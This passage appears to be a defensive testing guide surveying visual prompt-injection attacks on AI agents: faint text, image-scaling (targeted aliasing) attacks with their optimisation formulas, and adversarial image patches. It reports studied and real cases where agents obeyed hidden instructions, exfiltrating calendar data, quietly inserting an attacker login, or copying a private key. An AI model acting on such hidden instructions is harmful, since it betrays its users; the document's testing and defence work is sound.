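Testing with a fixed list of hand-written attacks also underestimates the risk from people who keep trying. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports that 3.13% of attacks on computer-use agents in the public competition succeeded, with rates of 1.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 16.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still found at least one working attack on Opus 4.5 for 13 of the contest's 37 harmful behaviours, which also covered coding and tool use. If every attempt had an independent 1.1% chance of success, an attacker with 100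 attempts would have a 1 − 0.989¹⁰⁰, or about 67%, chance of succeeding at least once. A tester who runs each case once and sees no failures has not ruled out a 1.1% success rate. Even Saban's 140 trials without a success are consistent with a true rate of up to 2.6%.

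## Testing against text that people miss and models read

A user watching an agent work might notice a legible instruction, though few people read a privacy policy closely enough to spot one there. An attacker can prevent this by making the text too faint for a person to notice, or by using an image-scaling attack, in which the text appears only after the client shrinks the picture. A tester can find faint text on the display, but an image-scaling attack may leave nothing readable there, so the tester has to examine the picture that the client sends to the model.

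### Text too faint to notice

Artem Chaikin of the browser company Brave found a working example in October 2025 in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, which lets users ask questions about screenshots of web pages. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib describe how Chaikin hid instructions in an image by writing them in pale blue on yellow. When the user captured the page, Comet passed the hidden words to its language model without separating them from the user's question, and the words directed the assistant to misuse its browser tools. Brave told Perplexity on 1 October and published the details on 21 October, but did not report a success rate.

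Chaikin and Sahib suspect that Comet used optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns text in an image into characters with positions, but they couldn't confirm this because Comet is not open source. If OCR extracted the words, Comet held them as ordinary text before the model received them, and a defender could have inspected them with a text filter. A vision-language model that reads the pixels directly provides no extracted text to filter beforehand. Comet's users chose when to take a screenshot, whereas a computer-use agent takes one at every step.

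Pixel values give a more useful measure of faintness than the word "invisible". A display stores the brightness of each colour as a number from 0 to 255. If a program draws text over a background at opacity α, each pixel in the letters gets the value

(1 − α) × background + α × text

Black text at 2% opacity on a white background has a pixel value of about 250 (0.98 × 255), five levels darker than the background. The difference is about 13 levels at 5% opacity and 51 at 20%.

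In *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested text at these strengths on Android phones. Their attack uses a malicious app that has permission to draw over other apps. The app covers the screen with a transparent window that lets touches through, and writes nearly transparent text in it. Six models had to read the sentence "This is a line of text" at five opacities, with 20 trials at each. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-4V read it every time, even at 2%. At that opacity, Qwen3-VL-Plus read it in 19 of 20 trials and AutoGLM-Phone, a small model built for phone agents, in 18.

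The sentence contains no instruction, so these figures measure whether models read the text, not whether they obey it. The evidence that people would miss the text is also weaker than the evidence that models read it. Zhang, Xie and colleagues put the limit of human vision at roughly 5% opacity, citing a 1968 study of how well people see striped patterns, but they tested no people themselves. Users might see the text on a bright phone in a dark room, and many would probably notice it at 20% opacity.

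The same malicious app can also hide text at full strength. The display's rounded corners, like its camera cutout, hide pixels that the screenshot still contains. For a corner of radius R, the hidden strip at a distance y below the top edge has a width of

w = R − √(R² − (R − y)²)

At 12 pixels below the edge, a rounded corner hides 38 pixels if its radius is 80 and 91 pixels if its radius is 150, enough for a few small words. All five agents that Zhang, Xie and colleagues tested recognised a short command there. A reviewer who looks only at the saved screenshot can read the command and might assume that the user could too. The client can blank out the corners before sending the screenshot, although this is a workaround for a mismatch in the hardware.

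In one demonstration in the study, AppAgent, an open-source phone agent, did obey a nearly transparent notice telling it to wait before its next screenshot. The delay gave the malicious app time to alter the stored screenshot, and the altered image led the agent to type a string that the controlling PC ran as a harmless command to write a file. The attack depended on two faults in the client, which kept screenshots where other apps could change them and passed the model's text to a command shell. One demonstration shows that the attack is possible but can't establish its success rate.

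In July 2026, the AI security company DeepKeep reported that hidden instructions worked on newer models and named the technique InkJect. *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) describes a test in which a developer asked a model to add a basic information page to a website. The hidden instructions were in an image in a public code repository that the model consulted. The model added a login system with administrator credentials that gave the attacker full access, and the developer saw no sign of it.

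One version of InkJect uses white or almost white letters on a white background. The letters must differ slightly from the background, because letters of exactly the same colour would leave nothing in the pixels to read. The other version rotates or distorts the letters until OCR fails, though the models still read them. A person who opened the picture might also read them, so this version tests a scanner and provides little evidence about what people miss.

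According to the Russian news report *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ* (Antipov, 2026), GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 all carried out the instructions in both versions, although they would have refused the same commands as plain text. If that is right, a model's resistance to typed commands does not carry over to images. The size of the gap is unknown because Davison writes only that success rates varied between models. The tests were also coding tasks in which the model opened an image file, so an agent that sees the same image as a small part of a screenshot may behave differently.

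Attackers on the open web can hide text from people without using an image. Khodayari and colleagues counted too little contrast between text and background as one of the conditions that made an injection on a live page invisible.

A tester can put the same harmless marker on a page at several strengths, from plainly legible to only a few pixel-value levels away from the background. People who don't know about the marker should then use the page on an ordinary display and report what they read. The agent is exposed at the strengths where people miss the marker but the model reports it. The tester should then replace the marker with an instruction that has a harmless, observable effect, such as opening a particular link. Testing the same instruction in legible form shows whether hiding it changes how often the agent follows it.

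Some markers should differ from the background in colour but hardly in brightness. Zhang, Xie and colleagues hid content in the colour part of an image and report that every model they tested could extract it. A check that first converts the screenshot to greyscale could therefore miss such an attack.

These tests have to go through the real client, because shrinking a screenshot weakens faint text. A vertical stroke one pixel wide and five levels darker than the page covers four of the 16 pixels in a 4 × 4 block. If the client averages that block into one pixel, the difference falls to 5 × 4/16, or 1.25 levels. Larger letters survive better, as does text that the agent later captures with a zoom action.

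### How shrinking can change a picture

Some clients shrink a picture without averaging its pixels. If a client reduces each side to a quarter of its length, every block of 16 pixels becomes one. Nearest-neighbour sampling, the simplest method, copies one pixel from each block and discards the other 15.

Now take a light grey area in which every pixel has the value 200. An attacker changes only the pixel that the client will copy, from 200 to 40. In the shrunken picture the whole block becomes 40, which is nearly black. If the client averages the block instead, the result is

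(15 × 200 + 40) / 16 = 190

Averaging reduces the 160-level change in one pixel to 10 levels. By darkening the sampled pixel in the right blocks, the attacker can write dark letters that appear after nearest-neighbour sampling, while the full-size picture has only scattered dark dots. To get equally dark letters after averaging, the attacker would have to darken all 16 pixels in each of those blocks by 160 levels, and a person would then see the letters at full size.

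Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, traced image-scaling attacks in general to this unequal influence of pixels. Most resizing methods slide a small window across the picture and compute each new pixel as a weighted sum of the old pixels inside it. The window moves by β = n/n′ pixels at a time, where n is the old length of a row and n′ the new one. If β is greater than the window's width, the window skips some pixels. In one of their examples, a bilinear window two pixels wide reduces a row of nine pixels to two. The first new pixel is the average of the third and fourth old ones and the second is a copy of the seventh, so the other six have no effect.

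This attack has been called "targeted aliasing". Aliasing occurs when samples are too far apart to capture a fine pattern, and a different, coarser pattern appears instead. According to the Nyquist–Shannon theorem, a signal can be reconstructed only if the sampling rate is at least twice its highest frequency. An attacker deliberately adds detail too fine to meet this condition, exactly at the points where the resizing method samples the image.

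Formally, the attacker starts with a harmless picture S, wants the model to receive a different picture T, and looks for the smallest change Δ that achieves this:

minimise ‖Δ‖₂² subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ ε

The first expression keeps the altered picture close to the original. The second requires every pixel of the shrunken picture to be within a small tolerance ε of the target. The formula doesn't include the vision model, so an attacker needs to know the resizing method and the output size, but not the model. An adversarial patch, by contrast, is optimised against a model's responses.

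Bilinear scaling, the default method in several common image libraries, can behave in the same way as nearest-neighbour scaling. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, point out that bilinear scaling in OpenCV and TensorFlow is effectively nearest-neighbour sampling when the reduction factor is an odd whole number. At a factor of three, the centre of each new pixel falls exactly on the middle one of three old pixels. That pixel gets full weight and its neighbours get none. An attacker who can choose the size of an uploaded picture can produce such a factor.

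Someone who controls only part of a web page has a harder task. The browser has usually already resized the attacker's picture, and scrolling changes where it falls on the sampling grid. The client may also shrink the screenshot only slightly. Under the limits in Anthropic's sample code, a screenshot of a 1512 × 982 display is scaled by 0.88, and even nearest-neighbour sampling would keep 77% of the pixels. A screenshot of a 3840 × 2160 display is scaled by 0.37 and would keep only 14%, so an attacker has far more pixels that the user sees but the model does not receive. A developer can avoid the problem by giving the agent a display small enough that its screenshots don't need shrinking.

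### Attacks on deployed products

*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows that the attack works outside the laboratory, against Gemini's web interface and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, Vertex AI Studio, Genspark, and Google's command-line assistant Gemini CLI.

In the Gemini CLI attack, a user uploaded a picture that looked harmless at full size. When the system shrank it, instructions became legible to the model. The assistant was connected to Zapier, a service that automates tasks across other programs, in a default configuration that approved every tool call without asking the user. The model followed the instructions and sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. The attack meets the standard of end-to-end success because the data left the account.

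Products resize pictures in different ways, so the researchers first sent each one test patterns, such as checkerboards and concentric circles, and inferred its resizing method from the distortions. Keeping the method secret therefore offers little protection. The report gives no success rates. All the attacks used pictures that someone supplied directly to an assistant, so they don't show how often a picture inside a web page would still work after both the browser and the client had resized it.

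Trail of Bits advises developers to limit the size of uploads rather than shrink images. If a product has to transform an image, it should show the user the version that the model receives. Vertex AI Studio instead displayed the full-size image while the model received the smaller one. A preview of the model's version would expose text that appears when an image is shrunk, but it would not help with pale blue text on yellow, which is just as faint in the preview. The researchers consider confirmation before sensitive actions a stronger defence than any treatment of the image.

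They also warn against relying on whichever resizing method seems least vulnerable. Quiring and colleagues are more optimistic about fixing the resizing step. They recommend area scaling, which gives every pixel equal weight, or a filter that replaces the influential pixels with values estimated from their neighbours, and they conclude that the filter prevents every variant of the attack. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2022), however, found that most existing scaling defences failed once the attack also exploited weaknesses in the model that receives the resized image. The two results are compatible because averaging takes away an attacker's control over individual pixels, but the model may still misread the averaged picture.

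### Success rates that depend on the picture's size

Two later studies measured how often attacks of this kind succeed against vision-language models. In *Chameleon*, published in December 2025, Zeeshan and Satti altered a picture repeatedly, using the model's answers to decide which changes to keep. They tested two search methods on Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 20 images and running 100 trials of each method. One method succeeded in 87 trials and the other in 91. The abstract gives a lower success rate of 84.5%, compared with 32.1% for attacks that did not adapt.

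These percentages are weak evidence that the model read hidden instructions. A trial counted as a success when the model's answer or decision changed in the intended way, and the results do not separate cases in which it read hidden words from cases in which the altered pixels confused it. Zeeshan and Satti also report no results for the altered pictures at full size, so readers cannot tell how much the shrinking contributed. Success ranged only from 86% to 92% across resizing methods, which would be surprising for an attack aimed at the particular pixels that a method samples.

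The reported query counts are also hard to reconcile with the procedure, which queries the model once per iteration. The faster method averaged 23.4 iterations but only 12.47 calls per trial. According to the abstract, the attacks reduced an agent's decision accuracy by more than 45% in tasks with several steps, but the results section includes no agent experiment. The study gives good reason to test against attackers who adapt to a model's answers, but its figures are too unreliable for estimating their success.

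Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, included the missing control. They generated pictures of textured scenes, such as woven fabric and dense foliage, with a written instruction worked into the texture. Each model described the picture at 512 × 512 pixels and again after shrinking to 64 × 64. With b₅₁₂ and b₆₄ recording whether it recovered the instruction at each size, the attack success rate over N pictures is

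(1/N) × the number of pictures with b₅₁₂ = 0 and b₆₄ = 1

A picture therefore counts as a failure if its text is noticeable at full size. The 300 test cases combined 30 instructions with 10 scenes, and the researchers finalized the pictures before showing them to any of the four target models.

| Size the model received | Average success | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 58.75% | 54.33–62.67% |
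| 128 × 128 | 17.68% | 7.0–30.7% |
| 224 × 224 | 6.85% | at most 10.7% |
| 336 × 336 | 5.60% | at most 10.7% |

The steep fall is good news for most computer-use agents. A picture 512 pixels wide on the 1512 × 982 display from the earlier example would be about 451 pixels wide after shrinking. On the 3840 × 2160 display, it would shrink to about 191 pixels, between the table rows where success averaged 17.68% and 6.85%. Thumbnails can be as small as 64 pixels, but the user sees them at that size too. Zhao and colleagues describe the smallest size as a stress test and do not assume that deployed models work at that resolution.

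Their criterion also doesn't establish that people would miss the text. It compares a model's answers at two image sizes, and a person might find the instruction in the full-size picture by squinting or stepping back. The prompt asked the models what text they could see, so they were more likely to look for it than an agent working on another task would be.

The researchers then put the pictures on web pages with other controls, some ordinary and some belonging to the attacker. Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden instruction in 67.67% of cases, up from 37.33% in the baseline, but took a harmful action in only 4.00%, up from 2.33%. GPT-4o's reports rose from 12.67% to 30.33% and its harmful actions from 1.67% to 3.67%. If each agent worked through all 300 cases, Gemini took harmful actions in five more cases than in the baseline and GPT-4o in six more, and either increase could be due to chance.

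These results allow a rough split between reading and acting:

P(read and act) = P(read) × P(act, given read)

Gemini 3 Flash had about a 6% chance (4.00 / 67.67) of acting on an instruction it had reported, and GPT-4o had about a 12% chance. A model that reads faint text every time may therefore still be hard to steer with it, so testers need to measure both how often a model reads the text and how often it acts on what it reads. These low rates may not hold for other instructions, because the wording tested was not tailored to the agents' tasks and a more plausible request might succeed more often.

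### Filters that failed and a check that helped

Zhao and colleagues tried five general-purpose treatments on a separate set of 100 pictures, with an older Qwen model as the target. Without treatment, 68% of the attacks succeeded.

| Treatment | Attacks that still succeeded |
|---|---|
| Area resampling | 67% |
| Median filter | 67% |
| JPEG compression, then area resampling | 69% |
| Gaussian blur | 67% |
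| Random masking | 68% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Area resampling and reconstruction with a median filter are close to the remedies that Quiring and colleagues recommend, but they failed here, most likely because these pictures don't depend on a few influential pixels. The letters are broad patterns of light and dark that fine texture obscures at full size. Averaging and blurring remove the texture and leave the letters. Switching to area scaling therefore protects against the dots in the worked example but not against this kind of picture.

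ScaleGuard, Zhao and colleagues' proposed defence, compares readings of the same picture at different sizes. It uses one view at 512 pixels and nine smaller ones, made by applying three resizing methods at each of three sizes. ScaleGuard rejects the picture if text that is absent from the large view appears consistently in the small ones. Zeeshan and Satti had suggested this kind of check but had not built one.

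On 70 attack pictures, ScaleGuard cut successful attacks from 43 (61.4%) to 17 (24.3%), and it rejected none of 70 matching clean pictures. The researchers then gave the attacker access to the detector and one round of retraining. On 40 new attack pictures, 17 attacks (42.5%) succeeded without ScaleGuard and six (15.0%) with it. It again rejected no clean pictures. In both tests, more than a third of the attacks that would have worked without ScaleGuard still succeeded, and an attacker with more rounds of retraining might do better.

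ScaleGuard raised no false alarms in 70 pictures, which is consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to 5.1%. If the rate were 5% and errors were independent, 64% of tasks with 20 screenshots would trigger at least one false alarm. Screenshots might also be harder than the test scenes because they are full of small text, which a model can misread when it is blurred. At ten views per screenshot, such a task would require 200 views, and the study does not report how long they take. ScaleGuard also isn't designed to detect faint text, which the model can already read in the large view.

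Detectors for pixel-level scaling attacks have been studied for longer. Quiring, Müller and Rieck detected 99–100% of attacks that replaced the whole picture. When the attack changed only a small area, which is closer to what someone who controls part of a screen could do, their best methods detected about 90%. Those methods look for regular peaks in the picture's frequency spectrum, and an attacker who knew about them could evade them. Methods that compare neighbouring pixels detected at least three-quarters of the local attacks and were harder for an informed attacker to evade, so the researchers recommend using both.

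### Comparing the rates and logging the right picture

Each study counted something different as success:

| Test | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xie and colleagues, text at 2% opacity | The model read a harmless sentence | 90–100% |
| Zeeshan and Satti | The model's decision changed | 87–91% |
| Zhao and colleagues, pictures at 64 × 64 | The model read the text in the small picture but not in the large one | 54–63% |
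| Zhao and colleagues, web pages | The agent took a harmful action | About 4% |

This table does not show that faint text is more dangerous than image scaling, because nobody measured how often agents act on text at 2% opacity. The strict condition at full size also excludes pictures an attacker could still use, since a model that reads the text at both sizes is no safer than one that reads it only at the smaller size.

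The choice of judging model changed the attack success rate even more in the ScaleGuard test than in *INFUSE*. The rate for undefended attacks was 61.4% with a judging model that gave credit for partial recovery of the text, but 15.7% with a stricter one that required an exact match. The defence still appeared to help under the stricter judge, reducing the rate to 5.7%. A test report should therefore include the scoring rule and some of the borderline answers.

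To interpret a result, a tester needs the exact image that the model received, saved after the client has shrunk, annotated and compressed it. A separate capture of the display may not match that image. Four of the five phone agents that Zhang, Xie and colleagues studied first saved the screenshot to storage that other apps could change. In at least 19 of 20 trials per agent, a malicious app altered the file before the agent collected it, and a separate capture would have shown a clean screen. The fifth agent, MobA, sent the screenshot straight to the PC, so there was no stored file to alter.

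The log should also include the full-size capture and record the resizing library, its version, the method, and the image's dimensions before and after resizing. A reviewer can then repeat the resizing and check whether the result matches the resized image in the log. If it doesn't, something else changed the image. The provider may also shrink an image that exceeds its limits, in which case the client's log does not hold the version the model received. Keeping every image within the published limits makes this less likely. Zoomed captures need their own log entries.

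Reviewers should enlarge the saved screenshot and increase the contrast in small regions. Increasing it across the whole screenshot usually does nothing, because a typical screen already contains both black and white. Zhang, Xie and colleagues suggest enhancing the contrast before the model receives the screenshot, but they expect this to give only partial protection. Making faint text clearer to a model that can already read it achieves little unless something also checks the text. But the same step can help a person searching the log see what the user missed.

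The log should record whether the model reported the hidden text, as well as which actions it attempted and which it completed. Testers should restrict such detailed logging to sandboxes with invented accounts.

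## Testing against images optimised to steer a particular model

An image can steer an agent without containing any words. An adversarial patch is an image region whose pixels an attacker has optimised to make a model produce a chosen output. To a person it looks like an ordinary, perhaps slightly grainy picture, and enlarging it or raising the contrast reveals no message. The kettle seller could use one as a product photo.

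The attacker normally needs the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone can download these for an open model, while companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep theirs private. A defender therefore needs more of this testing if the agent runs an open model.

### How the attacker chooses the pixels

A vision-language model writes its reply one token at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. The attacker decides on a reply, such as a command to open a link, and looks for small pixel changes that make the model likely to write it. Let y₁ … yₙ be the tokens of that reply, p the text the model receives, x the screenshot and δ the change to the pixels. The attacker then solves

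minimise over δ: −Σⱼ log P(yⱼ | y₁ … yⱼ₋₁, p, x + δ)

subject to |δ| ≤ ε for every colour value inside the patch, and δ = 0 outside it

The sum is small when the model assigns a high probability to every token of the chosen reply. The limit ε keeps the change faint. At ε = 16/255, a common choice, no colour value moves by more than 16 levels, roughly as much as black text at 5% opacity darkens a white page. The attacker needs the model's parameters because this formula, unlike the one for image-scaling attacks, contains the model's probabilities P.

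A program with access to the model's parameters can calculate whether slightly raising each colour value in the image would make the reply more or less likely. It shifts all the values a little in whichever direction makes the reply more likely, reduces any change larger than ε to ε, and repeats. Changing a single value by 16 levels would have no effect, but a patch of 700 × 500 pixels has 1.05 million colour values, and their small effects add up.

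To produce a long target reply reliably, the model must give every token in it a probability close to 100%. Aichberger and colleagues used one target reply of 33 tokens. If the model gave each token a 50% chance, the whole reply would appear about once in 8.6 billion attempts. At 99% per token, it would appear in 0.99³³, or about 72%, of attempts.

### From a single image to a whole screen

The first attacks of this kind gave the image directly to the model. In *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2023) steered fairly simple open models with altered images and sounds, without limiting the size of the changes or trying to hide them. In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) attacked models that could use tools. According to Aichberger and colleagues, such an image could make the model email sensitive data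 to the attacker.

The attacker controls only a patch of the screenshot, and several programs process the screenshot before the model receives it. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, so the attacker has to account for it when optimising the patch. If the agent uses a screen parser, the parser may draw a numbered box across the patch and overwrite some of its pixels. The patch might also change which elements the parser detects, and therefore the text list that the model receives. The calculation that adjusts the pixels can't pass through the parser, so Aichberger and colleagues chose a region without boxes and repeatedly checked that none had appeared there.

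The tests used an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model in Windows Agent Arena, a test environment for agents that operate Windows. The patch filled about one-seventh of the screen, either in the desktop wallpaper or as the picture in a social media post. One target reply would have overflowed the computer's memory, and another would have opened a pornographic website. An attempt counted as a success only if the model's output matched the target reply exactly.

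A patch optimised for a single request and a single screen worked every time on that pair. With new requests on the same screen, it worked in 31–100% of attempts, but it never worked on new screens. Patches optimised over every combination of 12 requests and 12 screens also worked on combinations not used in the optimisation. They worked every time when the model always chose its most likely token, and in 75–90% of attempts when it chose tokens at random according to their probabilities. With a different screen parser, these rates fell to 40–98% and 24–71% respectively.

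The new screens differed from the old ones less than real screens differ from each other. Icons moved, but nothing covered the wallpaper patch. The post with the patch always came first in the feed, although the other posts changed. The same method mostly failed in Zhang, Li and colleagues' tests, where the picture's position varied.

In a more realistic test, the agent started from an empty desktop and had to open the browser and find the social media site itself. The researchers added a patch to its screenshots once it reached the site. The patches worked in 38–67% of attempts on new screens, so the record of earlier steps weakened the attack but did not stop it.

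### Website owners and advertisers

Two other studies make different assumptions about who places the image. In *EnvInjection* (Wang, Bloch and colleagues, 2025), later renamed *WebInject*, the attacker owns the web page or has broken into it, can rewrite its source code, and has the model's parameters. The attacker changes pixels faintly across the page, without adding readable text. Code in the page redraws the rendered page with the altered pixels and keeps the real buttons on top, invisible but still working.

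Optimised images made five open models output the exact action the attacker wanted, usually a click at a random point, in 96.3–97.5% of cases. Pop-ups with readable instructions succeeded in at most 34.5% of cases on the same models. The researchers scored the models' outputs and did not check what a click would have led to.

The same study found that earlier work had overlooked the monitor's colour profile, which slightly changes the colours a page specifies. The screenshot records the changed colours. When the researchers optimised pixels on a screenshot and put them into the page without allowing for this conversion, the attack never worked. It did work after they trained a small network to imitate the conversion for a particular monitor. This might be easier against a service that gives all its customers' agents the same virtual display, because the attacker would have only one display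 to prepare for.

Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, assume the attacker is a merchant or advertiser on an honest website. The attacker controls a region of about 300 × 300 pixels and can't change the page's code, but again has full access to an open model. The attack uses an optimised picture with no written instruction. An image generator produces a picture that fits in with the page, and the program adds faint noise to its darkest pixels.

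The researchers tested 163 tasks on stored screenshots from 137 websites. Four open models running in SeeAct, a framework for web agents, described the attacker's chosen action in 95–98% of cases. In 70–97%, they also named the correct button in the next step. No browser carried out these actions. The method starts from one particular screenshot, so the rates are more comparable to Aichberger and colleagues' results on a single known screen than to a test on changing pages. Each image took about an hour to make.

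In a further test, 30 people compared pairs of screenshots and picked the one that looked malicious. Each pair contained a *MIRAGE* screenshot and one with a rival attack, such as a pop-up or a written command. People picked the *MIRAGE* screenshot in 22 of 300 comparisons according to the results table, although the text gives a total of eight. The test shows that *MIRAGE* screenshots look less suspicious than the rival attacks, but a person who saw one alone might still notice something odd.

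An unrelated study of phone agents, also called *MIRAGE* (2026), plants readable text in user reviews, so its results say nothing about optimised pixels.

### From the model's reply to a change on the computer

All these tests scored what the model wrote. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also checked what happened to the computer. The researchers combined 15 harmful goals, two web pages and four harmless tasks into 120 cases, and ran each on five open models. The goals included copying a private login key into another folder, deleting course notes and stopping a VPN service. The researchers optimised each patch against the model they then tested, and kept it at a fixed place on the page.

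The tests measured whether the model produced the target text, whether the action parser recognised the attacker's action in the reply, and whether the intended change occurred on the computer.

| Model | Target text | Accepted action | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
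| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All 600 cases | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

The researchers measured the target text offline, on prepared images, and the other two results in live runs, so dividing 47.0 by 84.5 does not give the share of hijacked replies that the parser accepts. In a live run the browser renders the page first, and cropping or compression may damage the patch before the model receives it. Some of the loss between the first two columns could have occurred before the model wrote anything. The last two columns both come from live runs, where 282 accepted actions led to 122 real changes, or 43%.

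Results also varied widely between models. Qwen3.5-4B accounts for 67 of the 122 real changes, and without it the average rate falls from 20.3% to 11.5%. UI-TARS produced the target text every time but misclicked or repeated itself in the live runs, so its rate of zero reflects poor execution rather than resistance, as it did in Cao and colleagues' tests of readable instructions. EvoCUA often kept inspecting the page without acting.

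Some conditions favoured the attacker. All four harmless tasks required the agent to open a terminal, the window in which it types commands, as did the attacks. Cao and colleagues had found that agents follow an injected instruction more readily when it resembles the task. The patches could also change each colour value by about 32 levels. Wang, Bloch and colleagues say researchers generally regard changes of up to half that size as hard to notice. The 20.3% is best read as the rate for a well-prepared attacker whose target is already doing similar work.

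In one successful attack, the agent opened a terminal, copied the file the attacker wanted and then went back to installing the program the user had asked for. A user who checked only whether the installation had worked would have found nothing wrong. Copying a key to another folder on the same machine does not yet give it to the attacker, but it is an unauthorised change, and comparing the file system before and after the run would reveal it.

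### What happens when the image moves

Liu and colleagues also tested how precisely their patch had to be placed. At its original position, it produced the target text in 11 of 12 attempts. When they moved it to eight positions around the original, it failed in all 96 attempts. This is likely because vision models divide a picture into small squares, so a shift changes which pixels the model processes together.

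A patch this fragile would be of little use to a seller, because search results change order from one visit to the next. Liu and colleagues had optimised theirs for a single position, whereas Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, designed theirs to work when its position changes.

Numbered labels can change between pages, so an image that always makes the model write "click 3" will select a competitor's kettle once the attacker's kettle becomes item 7. The researchers therefore optimised each image across many versions of a page, with different positions, neighbouring products and labels. They also targeted only the few words of the reply that the action parser uses, since the parser discards the model's explanation. Attacks on those few words succeeded in 91.9% of cases on average, compared with 70.4% for attacks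 on the whole reply.

The 91.9% figure comes from 2,250 tasks on 13 public websites and a test shop. An attack counted as successful only if the browser carried out the click on the attacker's item. The researchers swapped the pictures inside their own browser, so nothing reached the real sites. They included only tasks in which the agent chose a different item when shown the unaltered picture. The strongest earlier method, from Zhang, Li and colleagues, reached 17.4% under the same rules.

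Movement still reduced success, but far less than in *AgentHijack*. In a test with four competing products, the success rate fell from 96.8% with no shift to 85.6% under the largest shift. When the neighbouring products changed as well, the rate was 80.0%. Success was lowest, at 69–80%, on home-services sites, where thumbnails are often smaller.

These positions were slots of similar size on a familiar page layout, so an image might not work in other positions or on other pages, but the result does show that a shop can't rely on reshuffling its products. The models were also old, mostly from 2023 and 2024, though a study with newer open models reached a similar conclusion.

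In *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, Seip and Hein (2026) placed one altered product photo among five products, at a position the attacker could not predict. They changed each colour value by at most eight levels. They designed the changes to concentrate the model's attention on the photo, rather than to produce a particular reply. Attention here means the weights that determine how much each part of the input affects the next token. Four open models chose the product in 83.7% of cases on average, compared with 20.7% when the photo was unaltered.

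Writing "Choose this product" on the photo raised the rate only to 35.5%. Invisible changes therefore worked better on these models than a readable instruction, although a better-worded instruction might have done more. The attack was weaker on a copy of an accommodation site with eight listings, where the models chose the attacker's listing 50.5% of the time, up from 11.2% without the attack. The rate under attack there ranged from 25.5% for GLM-4.6V to 89.4% for Qwen3-VL.

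This kind of attack is hard to recognise from the agent's behaviour, because the user asked it to buy one of the products. The attack also gives the agent no instruction to reject. Specifying in the system prompt which sources the models should trust lowered the attack's success rate by at most 7.5 percentage points.

### Whether a patch works on another model

Transfer means that an attack built against one model works on another. It matters because an outsider often can't tell which model an agent runs.

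| Study | The image was made for | Researchers tested it on | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aichberger and colleagues | Three Llama 3.2 models | A fourth Llama 3.2 model | The exact 33-token reply | Little or no success |
| Han and colleagues | One open model | A close relative of that model | A click on the attacker's item | 81.2–93.5% |
| Han and colleagues | One open model | An unrelated open model | A click on the attacker's item | 4.5–23.8% |
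| Seip and Hein | One open model | Versions that others had trained further | Choosing the attacker's product | 35.0–94.0% |
| Seip and Hein | Three open models | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4-nano | Choosing the attacker's product | Within a few points of an unaltered photo |

The results for related models in the first two rows seem to conflict, but the tasks differ in difficulty. Reproducing 33 tokens exactly fails if any token is wrong, whereas a click on one item from a short list depends on only a few tokens. A defender should therefore not assume that switching to a related model makes an agent safe.

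Developers who adapt an open model inherit much of its weakness. In Seip and Hein's tests, three of the four adapted models were within three percentage points of the original. The fourth, Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason2, was much less vulnerable but still chose the attacker's product in 35.0–57.8% of cases. An agent sold under a vendor's own name may be built on such a model, so buyers have reason to ask which model it uses.

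An attacker can also prepare one image for several models. Aichberger and colleagues optimised a patch for three Llama models, and it worked in at least 92% of attempts on each, even the largest, which has 90 billion parameters. Seip and Hein made one image for three unrelated open models, and its success rate was about 5–24 points lower than that of images made for each model separately.

Evidence from agents running closed models is thin and mixed. Wu, Shah and colleagues (2025) reported in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* that images optimised on CLIP, a family of open models that match pictures with text, hijacked web agents running OpenAI's GPT-4V in roughly 21–43% of cases. Seip and Hein tested two newer closed models, both small and inexpensive, and found almost no effect. Wang, Bloch and colleagues did not test closed models because they lacked the computing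 power, and Dai and colleagues describe their method as limited against them.

Optimised changes to ordinary photos can also mislead newer closed models. For *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), Jia, Qin and colleagues altered 1,000 photos so that five open models would process each one as if it showed something else. In August 2026, they asked closed models to describe the altered photos. The descriptions matched the false subject in 55.7–61.4% of cases for three versions of GPT-5.6, 75.6% for Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

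This result differs from an attack on an agent in three ways. The attacker altered the whole picture rather than part of a screen. The pictures measured only 224 × 224 pixels. A false description counted as a success if another model judged it at least 50% similar to the description of the intended subject. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports that a related attack on slightly older closed models succeeded in only 3–15% of cases under a stricter threshold of 90%.

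Making a model mistake a cat for a dog is much easier than making it write an exact command, and a similar mistake might be enough to mislead a shopping agent. For example, an agent asked to buy a red steel kettle might choose a plastic one because the photo was altered to make the model identify it as red steel. However, Seip and Hein tested four open models using Wu and colleagues' method, which alters a product photo to match a favourable text description. The models chose the product no more often than before.

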